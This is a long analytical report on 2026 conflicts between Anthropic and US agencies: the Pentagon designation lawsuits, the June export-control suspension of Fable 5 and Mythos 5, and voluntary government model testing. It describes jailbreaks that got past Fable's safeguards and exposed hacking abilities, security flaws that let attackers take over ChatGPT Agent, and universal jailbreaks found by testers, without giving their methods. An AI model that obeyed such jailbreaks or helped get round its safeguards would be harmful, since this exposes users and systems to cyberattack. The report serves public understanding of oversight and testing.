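Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. A 2010 law lets him exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems to guard against sabotage by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of risks, and companies must challenge decisions under it in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

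| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding unlawful retaliation, a denial of due process and no statutory basis for the designation |
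| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In April, D.C. Circuit judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The August and September decisions can both stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those contractors run for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide order and the ban on unrelated business.

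Neither case is over. The government appealed against the March injunction, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

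Congress may settle the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that the next defence appropriations bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

### The case for the Pentagon

Armed forces need to know that their equipment will work when they want to use it. If every supplier added its own moral conditions, officers might have to consult a company's policy or executives during an operation. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions to their limits. Such calls would be unworkable during a missile attack. Voters can also replace a president whose military policy they dislike, but not Anthropic's management.

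Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, argued that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract clause, not for its views. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after he refused the clause.

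Katsas also thought the 2018 law fitted the facts. It covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and he held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic can't switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but its training shapes how each new version behaves, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". On his reading, a lab that trained its next model to refuse certain military tasks would deny the Pentagon that function.

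These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a security threat. They don't justify stopping a boot manufacturer from using Claude.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't dispute that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

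Hegseth threatened Anthropic with far more harm than an ordinary customer could. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, at least ten times as much, though the company had an interest in making the harm sound large. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

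The government's behaviour also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to installed models, and the government stopped defending the claim. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. In April, while Hegseth's designation under the 2018 law was in force, senior White House officials were discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

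Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and risking designation as a national security threat. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although the legislative history points to a different kind of threat.

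The two courts disagree about motive. Katsas found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, whereas Lin found that the speech was a substantial cause. Michael's memo partly supports both. He listed four things that had raised the risk: Anthropic's terms of service, its supposed demand for a role in approving operations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. The third is about speech, so Katsas's finding is hard to accept. But Lin's view that the memo rested mainly on Anthropic's public statements also goes too far, because the first two items concern the contract.

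The Pentagon's lawyers made Katsas's account harder to defend when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. Most likely, the refusal started the conflict and the public criticism made the punishment harsher.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

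American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade others to avoid it, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech, even through a third party. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done about the listed publications. The commission could not ban anything, but distributors withdrew the books, and the Court held this informal censorship unconstitutional.

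*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Some of the insurance programmes did break the law, and Vullo was entitled to pursue them, but she couldn't use that power to punish the NRA for its views.

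This is close to the idea of a bargaining tool, because an official can have good grounds for using a power and still use it for an improper end. The NRA won on principle but did not get compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic resembles the conduct in *Vullo* because it put pressure on Anthropic through other companies, but his refusal to buy Claude does not. For purchases, the closest precedent is a 1996 case about a rubbish collector in Kansas who had criticised the county officials who hired him. The Supreme Court held that governments can't end a contract to punish speech, but it told judges to weigh the contractor's rights against the government's legitimate interests as a buyer. Lin decided that this more lenient test didn't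 apply to Anthropic, because the government was using its power to govern, not its power as a customer, when it banned other companies from dealing with Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won under either test.

All of these cases protect speech, so they are less useful to a lab facing other kinds of pressure. If officials delayed a model until the lab gave the army a discount, and nobody had said anything in public, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would be little help. The lab would have to argue that the officials had exceeded their statutory powers or acted arbitrarily, and the D.C. Circuit has just read one such statute very broadly. A lab that complains publicly may therefore have a better legal case than one that negotiates privately, although according to the order, Hegseth first threatened designation only after the dispute became public.

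### The Pentagon's demands under the three tests

Hegseth applied the demand for "any lawful use" to every AI contract, so it treated labs equally. It is harder to judge whether the designation did, because only Anthropic received one and no other leading lab is known to have refused the clause. OpenAI's later surveillance clause suggests that the Pentagon was more flexible with a company it liked.

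Only some of the measures addressed the stated risk. Removing Claude from military systems would protect them from a saboteur at Anthropic, but getting Anthropic to sign the clause would not, because a saboteur would be willing to sign it. Banning the boot manufacturer from using Claude would not protect military systems either. The President's order also covered agencies with no role in national security.

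The government announced its penalties on social media before it had written down its reasons, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through its lawsuit. Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, and the designation stayed in force throughout.

The evidence that officials tied Anthropic's treatment to a demand is unusually direct, because nobody disputes Anthropic's account of the ultimatum on 24 February. The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in reliable software, and could have protected that interest by ending the contract. The ban on contractors and the government-wide order went well beyond that, and on this evidence officials were using security powers as a bargaining tool. It is less clear that they used the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law this way.

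### A government stake in OpenAI

Altman has suggested that the US government hold 5% of OpenAI. A respectable argument for public ownership is that if AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich, everyone should share in the gains. Altman made a version of this argument in 2021, when he proposed taxing large companies in shares and distributing the proceeds to all American adults, so OpenAI's current political needs don't fully explain the idea.

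However, his 2021 proposal covered every company above a certain size. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the government's share were worth $50 billion, a new safety rule that reduced the company's value by 2% would lose the government $1 billion on paper. That is small beside the federal budget, and the government already has a financial interest in the success of AI because it takes 21% of American companies' taxable profits. But the value of the stake would also depend on which lab wins customers, which has little effect on tax receipts.

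The political incentive may matter more than the money. Officials who had celebrated the investment would be embarrassed if a regulator then suspended OpenAI's best model, and they could easily help OpenAI by suspending a competitor's.

A government stake in OpenAI fails the test of equal treatment unless other labs get the same terms. It also has no obvious connection to safety, since owning shares doesn't make a model less dangerous. Voting rights could let the government demand precautions, but they would also give officials a private channel of influence over the company. Altman's suggestion is at least open to debate, but to meet the test of public reasons, any agreement would need to disclose what OpenAI received in return. Because he volunteered the idea, it looks more like an offer that could make officials lenient than like extraction by them. Neither description fits yet, because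 the suggestion hasn't changed any decision.

The government's investment in Intel shows how such a deal can arise under pressure. On 7 August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Fifteen days later Intel announced that the government would take about 10% of the company, paying largely with grants it had already awarded. Intel needed the money, and the government got no board seat, but the President's recent attack on its chief executive left the company in a poor position to refuse.

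### California as regulator and customer

California has bought access to Claude at a discount, and it also regulates Claude's maker, Anthropic, under SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law. The savings might lead the state to regulate Anthropic less strictly, and a lab might offer a low price in the hope that they will. Officials might also hint at stricter enforcement to get a better price.

In California, departments under the governor buy software, while the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, enforces SB 53. Because the people who save money from the discount don't impose the fines, it matters less that a saving of $5 million a year (an invented figure) would equal five of the law's maximum fines, which are $1 million per violation. At the Pentagon, by contrast, Hegseth controlled both the contract and the designation.

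Discounts for governments are also common. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, a far bigger discount than most customers could negotiate. Any suspicion about Anthropic's motives in California should extend to both companies' motives in Washington. Nearly free software can make agencies dependent on a supplier, and officials may become reluctant to suspend a model that their staff use every day.

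The deal passes the test of equal treatment if OpenAI or Google could have won the same business on similar terms. The discount doesn't address any safety risk, but saving money is a normal reason for a purchase, so it doesn't need to unless someone linked it to enforcement. Outsiders could check both points if California published the price, the competing offers and any contact between the buyers and the attorney general's office. A discount by itself is weak evidence of anything improper. Evidence that California had excused Anthropic from a duty it enforced against OpenAI would be much stronger.

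## Why were two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because the US Commerce Department told it that no foreign national could use them without an export licence. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone. Officials said that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that foreign spies might exploit the models. Anthropic said the flaw was minor. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company three months earlier, so many people suspected that the restriction was a second punishment.

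### The restrictions on Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, and then to about 40 more American companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Late that month it proposed adding about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Computing power is an odd concern for a safety overseer, and officials may have worried partly about their own access. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported that they wanted the model for federal agencies.

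OpenAI met less resistance. OpenAI and UK AISI both found in tests that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's "trusted access" programme for the model had looser limits than Glasswing. Yet Kahn (2026) pointed out in May, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, that the government did not examine that programme's growth as closely. He called the government's treatment of Mythos an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model.

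The White House later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (The Asia Business Daily), citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic took several days to name them and that the administration began to consider export controls. Officials suspected one of the 50, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

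The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, the security agencies' concern did not start with the flaw in Fable. The Post relied on anonymous sources. Gizmodo notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose chief executive raised the alarm about Fable.

### From launch to shutdown

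Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for Glasswing partners. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. One source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the launch date and did not object. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. These accounts differ, and there was no formal way to approve a model at the time. The June order was a week old, and agencies had not yet built the testing framework it called for.

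On 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

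The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the company was told on a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models, and was given no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

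### How an export law reached people inside the United States

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Sharing such technology with a Canadian engineer in Texas can therefore count as exporting it to Canada, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident.

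Commerce usually controls technology through public rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never been known to use one on a particular frontier model.

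The 12 June letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless applied to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

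The government's weakest legal claim is that using a model amounts to receiving it. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

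Commerce could argue that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But according to Harvard Law Review, the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers another defence in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Fable's safeguards couldn't block them. The legal question therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the safety question.

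No court resolved the dispute. Legion, a legal software start-up with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it could use the models again.

Anthropic's reason for shutting out Americans too is convincing. The order took effect at once, carried criminal penalties and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and even a check at login would have missed some people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into internal tools, which can pass along a foreign employee's request automatically.

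### The two accounts

David Sacks made the government's fullest public case on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the flaw made a cyberweapon usable and that the government acted "reluctantly". He denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason. Another official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

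Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique was narrow and, as far as Anthropic had seen, revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. After further tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three other models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. In one case, Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

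The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what the technique had actually produced with what other models could produce. Officials were worried about what Fable could do if someone got further past its safeguards, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Both sides could be right. **The crux is whether Amazon's technique, or an extension of it, could have unlocked the dangerous abilities.**

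Anthropic says it sets Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still far from anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique reached only this safety margin, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But it expected that someone would eventually find one for any model.

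The outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for Commerce, because Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that CAISI does the department's assessments. But CAISI may have run these tests after the letter, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

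Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was less complete than its second. Anthropic disclosed that Fable had identified flaws, but not that the model had written code to exploit one. Such code was central to Amazon's concern, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The code probably added little risk if Haiku could write it too, but its omission is a reason not to assume that a lab's first description of its own flaw is complete.

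The claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is hard to assess. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It announced the filter 18 days after the letter, and nobody could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes. So in practice, Amodei had to choose that afternoon between withdrawing the models and refusing. Officials can fairly reply that he could have paused Fable while his staff worked on the problem.

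### Did Amazon or Anthropic's own publicity cause the order?

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon also supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. But Amazon develops its own AI models too, so a setback for Anthropic could help one part of its business while hurting another.

The evidence doesn't suggest a plot against a rival. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government about the flaw, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's models. Still, he must have known that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. The other five companies deserve more attention because nobody has published their names. If some were direct competitors with no money in Anthropic, they had a clearer motive to exaggerate, though that would not show that the flaw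 was harmless.

Some critics blamed Anthropic. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of "life or death".

This criticism is partly fair. Anthropic had said that Mythos's abilities were too dangerous for the public, then sold a version whose safety depended on filters. Officials who took the warning seriously had good reason to be alarmed by any hole in those filters. But the warning was about Mythos without its safeguards, so it is little evidence of whether this particular hole was dangerous. If officials treat a lab's warnings as grounds for singling it out, other labs will say less about what their models can do, which would make oversight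 harder.

Anthropic can't complain that the government claimed a power to block models, because Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter. He had also asked for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, and the letter provided neither.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable remained offline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, his letter recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

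On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks these commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It adds that the detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

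In its own announcement that day, Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so we can't tell which of them officials had required.

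None of the published terms gives the government a discount, a contract or an end to Anthropic's lawsuits. If officials hoped the suspension would make Anthropic concede its dispute with the Pentagon, they failed.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and customers had a reason to try a rival every day the models were offline, so the company would probably have accepted much worse terms.

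### The suspension under the three tests

Officials had no known plans to put export controls on other labs' models. They could defend treating Anthropic differently over Mythos 5, which was, by Anthropic's own account, the strongest model at hacking. That is harder to defend for Fable if the flaw exposed no abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked.

However, officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the process wasn't "quite" optimal. The request suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, not only about Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, three days after its own launch. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily might explain the difference,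 as might the government's hostility to the company.

The order was much broader than the stated risk of Chinese or Russian spying. It cut off Britain and other allies, although Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. It also barred the company's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein feared this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials could argue that a spy can open an account from London, but the order didn't require Anthropic to shut out Americans, whose accounts a spy could also use.

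The public explanation also fits Fable better than Mythos 5. A hole in Fable's safeguards is a reason to suspend Fable, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and only trusted partners could use it. The dispute over the 50 extra organisations is a better reason to restrict Mythos 5, and Lutnick's decision to restore it first, to an approved list of American institutions, suggests that this dispute mattered. But an approved list would have been enough to address that dispute from the start, without withdrawing the model.

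The published conditions for release addressed the risk. All three concern security, and the new filter blocked the technique that Amazon had reported. Lutnick's public remark that Fable now had "alignment" with American interests is vaguer and could mean almost anything.

The reasons for the withdrawal were neither public nor open to review. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to approve it, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the issue. The need to keep the jailbreak secret doesn't explain why officials couldn't publish a summary of the evaluation or say who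 had carried it out.

Kessler also told Congress that labs now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June order. Whatever its original purpose, the suspension therefore gave the government leverage over every lab.

### What would settle the question

The evidence fits a real security concern that distrust of Anthropic made more severe. The security agencies reportedly wanted controls before anyone found the flaw, and officials lifted the controls after 18 days in return for promises about security. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of his break with Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the talks went more smoothly because Amodei stayed in the background while his co-founder Tom Brown met officials. A lab's choice of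 representative should not affect whether its model is dangerous, though it can affect how easily people reach an agreement.

Unlike the Pentagon, Commerce never had to hand over its emails, because Legion dropped its case. Several facts that could distinguish between the explanations are therefore still secret.

| Secret evidence | What would suggest a security concern | What would suggest punishment |
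|---|---|---|
| The government's evaluation of the flaw | Before the letter, testers found that the technique could unlock dangerous abilities | Nobody tested it, or the tests supported Anthropic |
| Tests of the technique on rival models | Rivals' models gave away much less | GPT-5.5 gave away as much, and officials did nothing |
| The National Security Agency's case for controls before the launch | Evidence that hostile states might obtain Mythos through a partner | Complaints about Anthropic's attitude |
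| Officials' messages on 11 and 12 June | Discussion of the flaw and of narrower remedies | Discussion of the Pentagon dispute or Anthropic's politics |
| The full terms of release | Every term concerns security | Some terms concern contracts, lawsuits or public criticism |

The messages might well contain both kinds of discussion. If so, the most useful evidence would be any sign of how officials would have treated a lab they liked if it had released the same model with the same flaw. If they would have given that lab a week to fix the problem, then they acted because of the danger, but hostility made their response harsher.

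## What do labs and governments exchange in voluntary testing?

Officials usually see a frontier model because the lab has agreed to show it to them. The June suspension was an exception. The lab gives up a secret and some of its staff's time, and in return it gets free work from people with rare skills and some benefits that have little to do with safety.

### What the agreements contain

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. The agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute promised feedback on how to make the models safer. The institute's successor, CAISI, has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST reported that CAISI had completed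 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released.

Labs often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards, which was the main point in dispute over Fable 5. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

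A lab can gain a safer product and some good publicity from voluntary testing, as OpenAI did in 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. After the release, CAISI's staff found two new security flaws that could let an attacker take control of that computer, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described the episode on its website.

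An agreement can also help a lab avoid stricter law. Sam Altman welcomed the August 2024 agreement a day after California's Assembly passed SB 1047, and said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. A year later, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat some labs as already complying with California's rules if they had made certain other commitments, such as a safety agreement with a federal body like CAISI. The state would then have excused labs from a legal duty because of a promise they could withdraw.

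Governments get early warning of new dangers and time to repair their own systems. They also get political credit, since officials can point to a testing programme without needing new legislation.

### Britain tests its business partners

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs agreed that governments should test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let UK AISI do so. Britain had no way to penalise them. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

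The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains UK AISI, also makes commercial arrangements with the labs. In February 2025 it announced a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services, the same day it gave the institute its present name. A July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of AI in government, and closer technical cooperation with UK AISI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a memorandum that promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. In January 2026 the department chose Anthropic to build an assistant for job seekers on the government's website.

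In Britain, one minister is responsible for both the institute that tests models and the government's deals with labs, while California separates its buyers from its enforcers. The memoranda aren't legally binding, and a government is entitled to seek investment, but a minister who has just celebrated a lab's plans for Britain has a reason to hope that the institute finds nothing embarrassing in the lab's next model.

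The British government has less to offer labs than the US government does, because UK AISI can't block a release. The most a lab could hope for is a favourable or discreet report. The institute's reports don't seem to have been especially favourable so far. In December 2025 it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. That is some evidence of independence, though criticising every lab at once is easier than singling out one that has just promised Britain a data centre.

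### From the May draft to the June order

American officials changed what they asked of labs several times between May and October 2026.

| Version | What labs would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May | Give access up to 90 days before release | National security agencies |
| June order | Give access up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" | Agencies led by the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count |
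| Framework, August | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| September accord | Adopt internal controls and hire an external auditor | A committee of the lab's own board |
| Task force statement, October | Report incidents immediately and repair any harm | Super Intelligence Force |

President Trump was due to sign the draft order on 21 May. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. Kahn reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called the President to object. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called to object. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system in practice,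 and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Trump explained that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Commerce Secretary gained a formal role. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the order was practically unchanged.

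The evidence that lobbying caused a change is stronger here than for most of the bills covered earlier, because the calls came hours before the signing and the President gave in at once. The evidence that the public lost much is weaker. A month may be too short to test a complicated model properly, but a longer wait also delays the hospitals and banks that need the model to find holes in their software. The industry was also divided. The labs with the strongest known hacking models supported the draft, and xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI only that month, so Musk was probably not objecting to government testing in general.

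This looks like privileged access but not capture, which requires repeated steering. The access was still remarkable. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, but very few of them could have telephoned the President on the morning of the signing.

### What the June order provides

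The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives officials up to 30 days with a model before the lab releases it to other "trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as ending at public release instead. If officials get the full 30 days and the partners then use the model for 60 days, officials will have seen it 90 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a lab could offer two days and still meet the terms.

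The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

In return, labs can ask in advance whether a model qualifies, and agencies must protect the labs' trade secrets. The President also told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", which gives labs a say in how it works, and ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement as "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up an extensive system for reviewing models before release.

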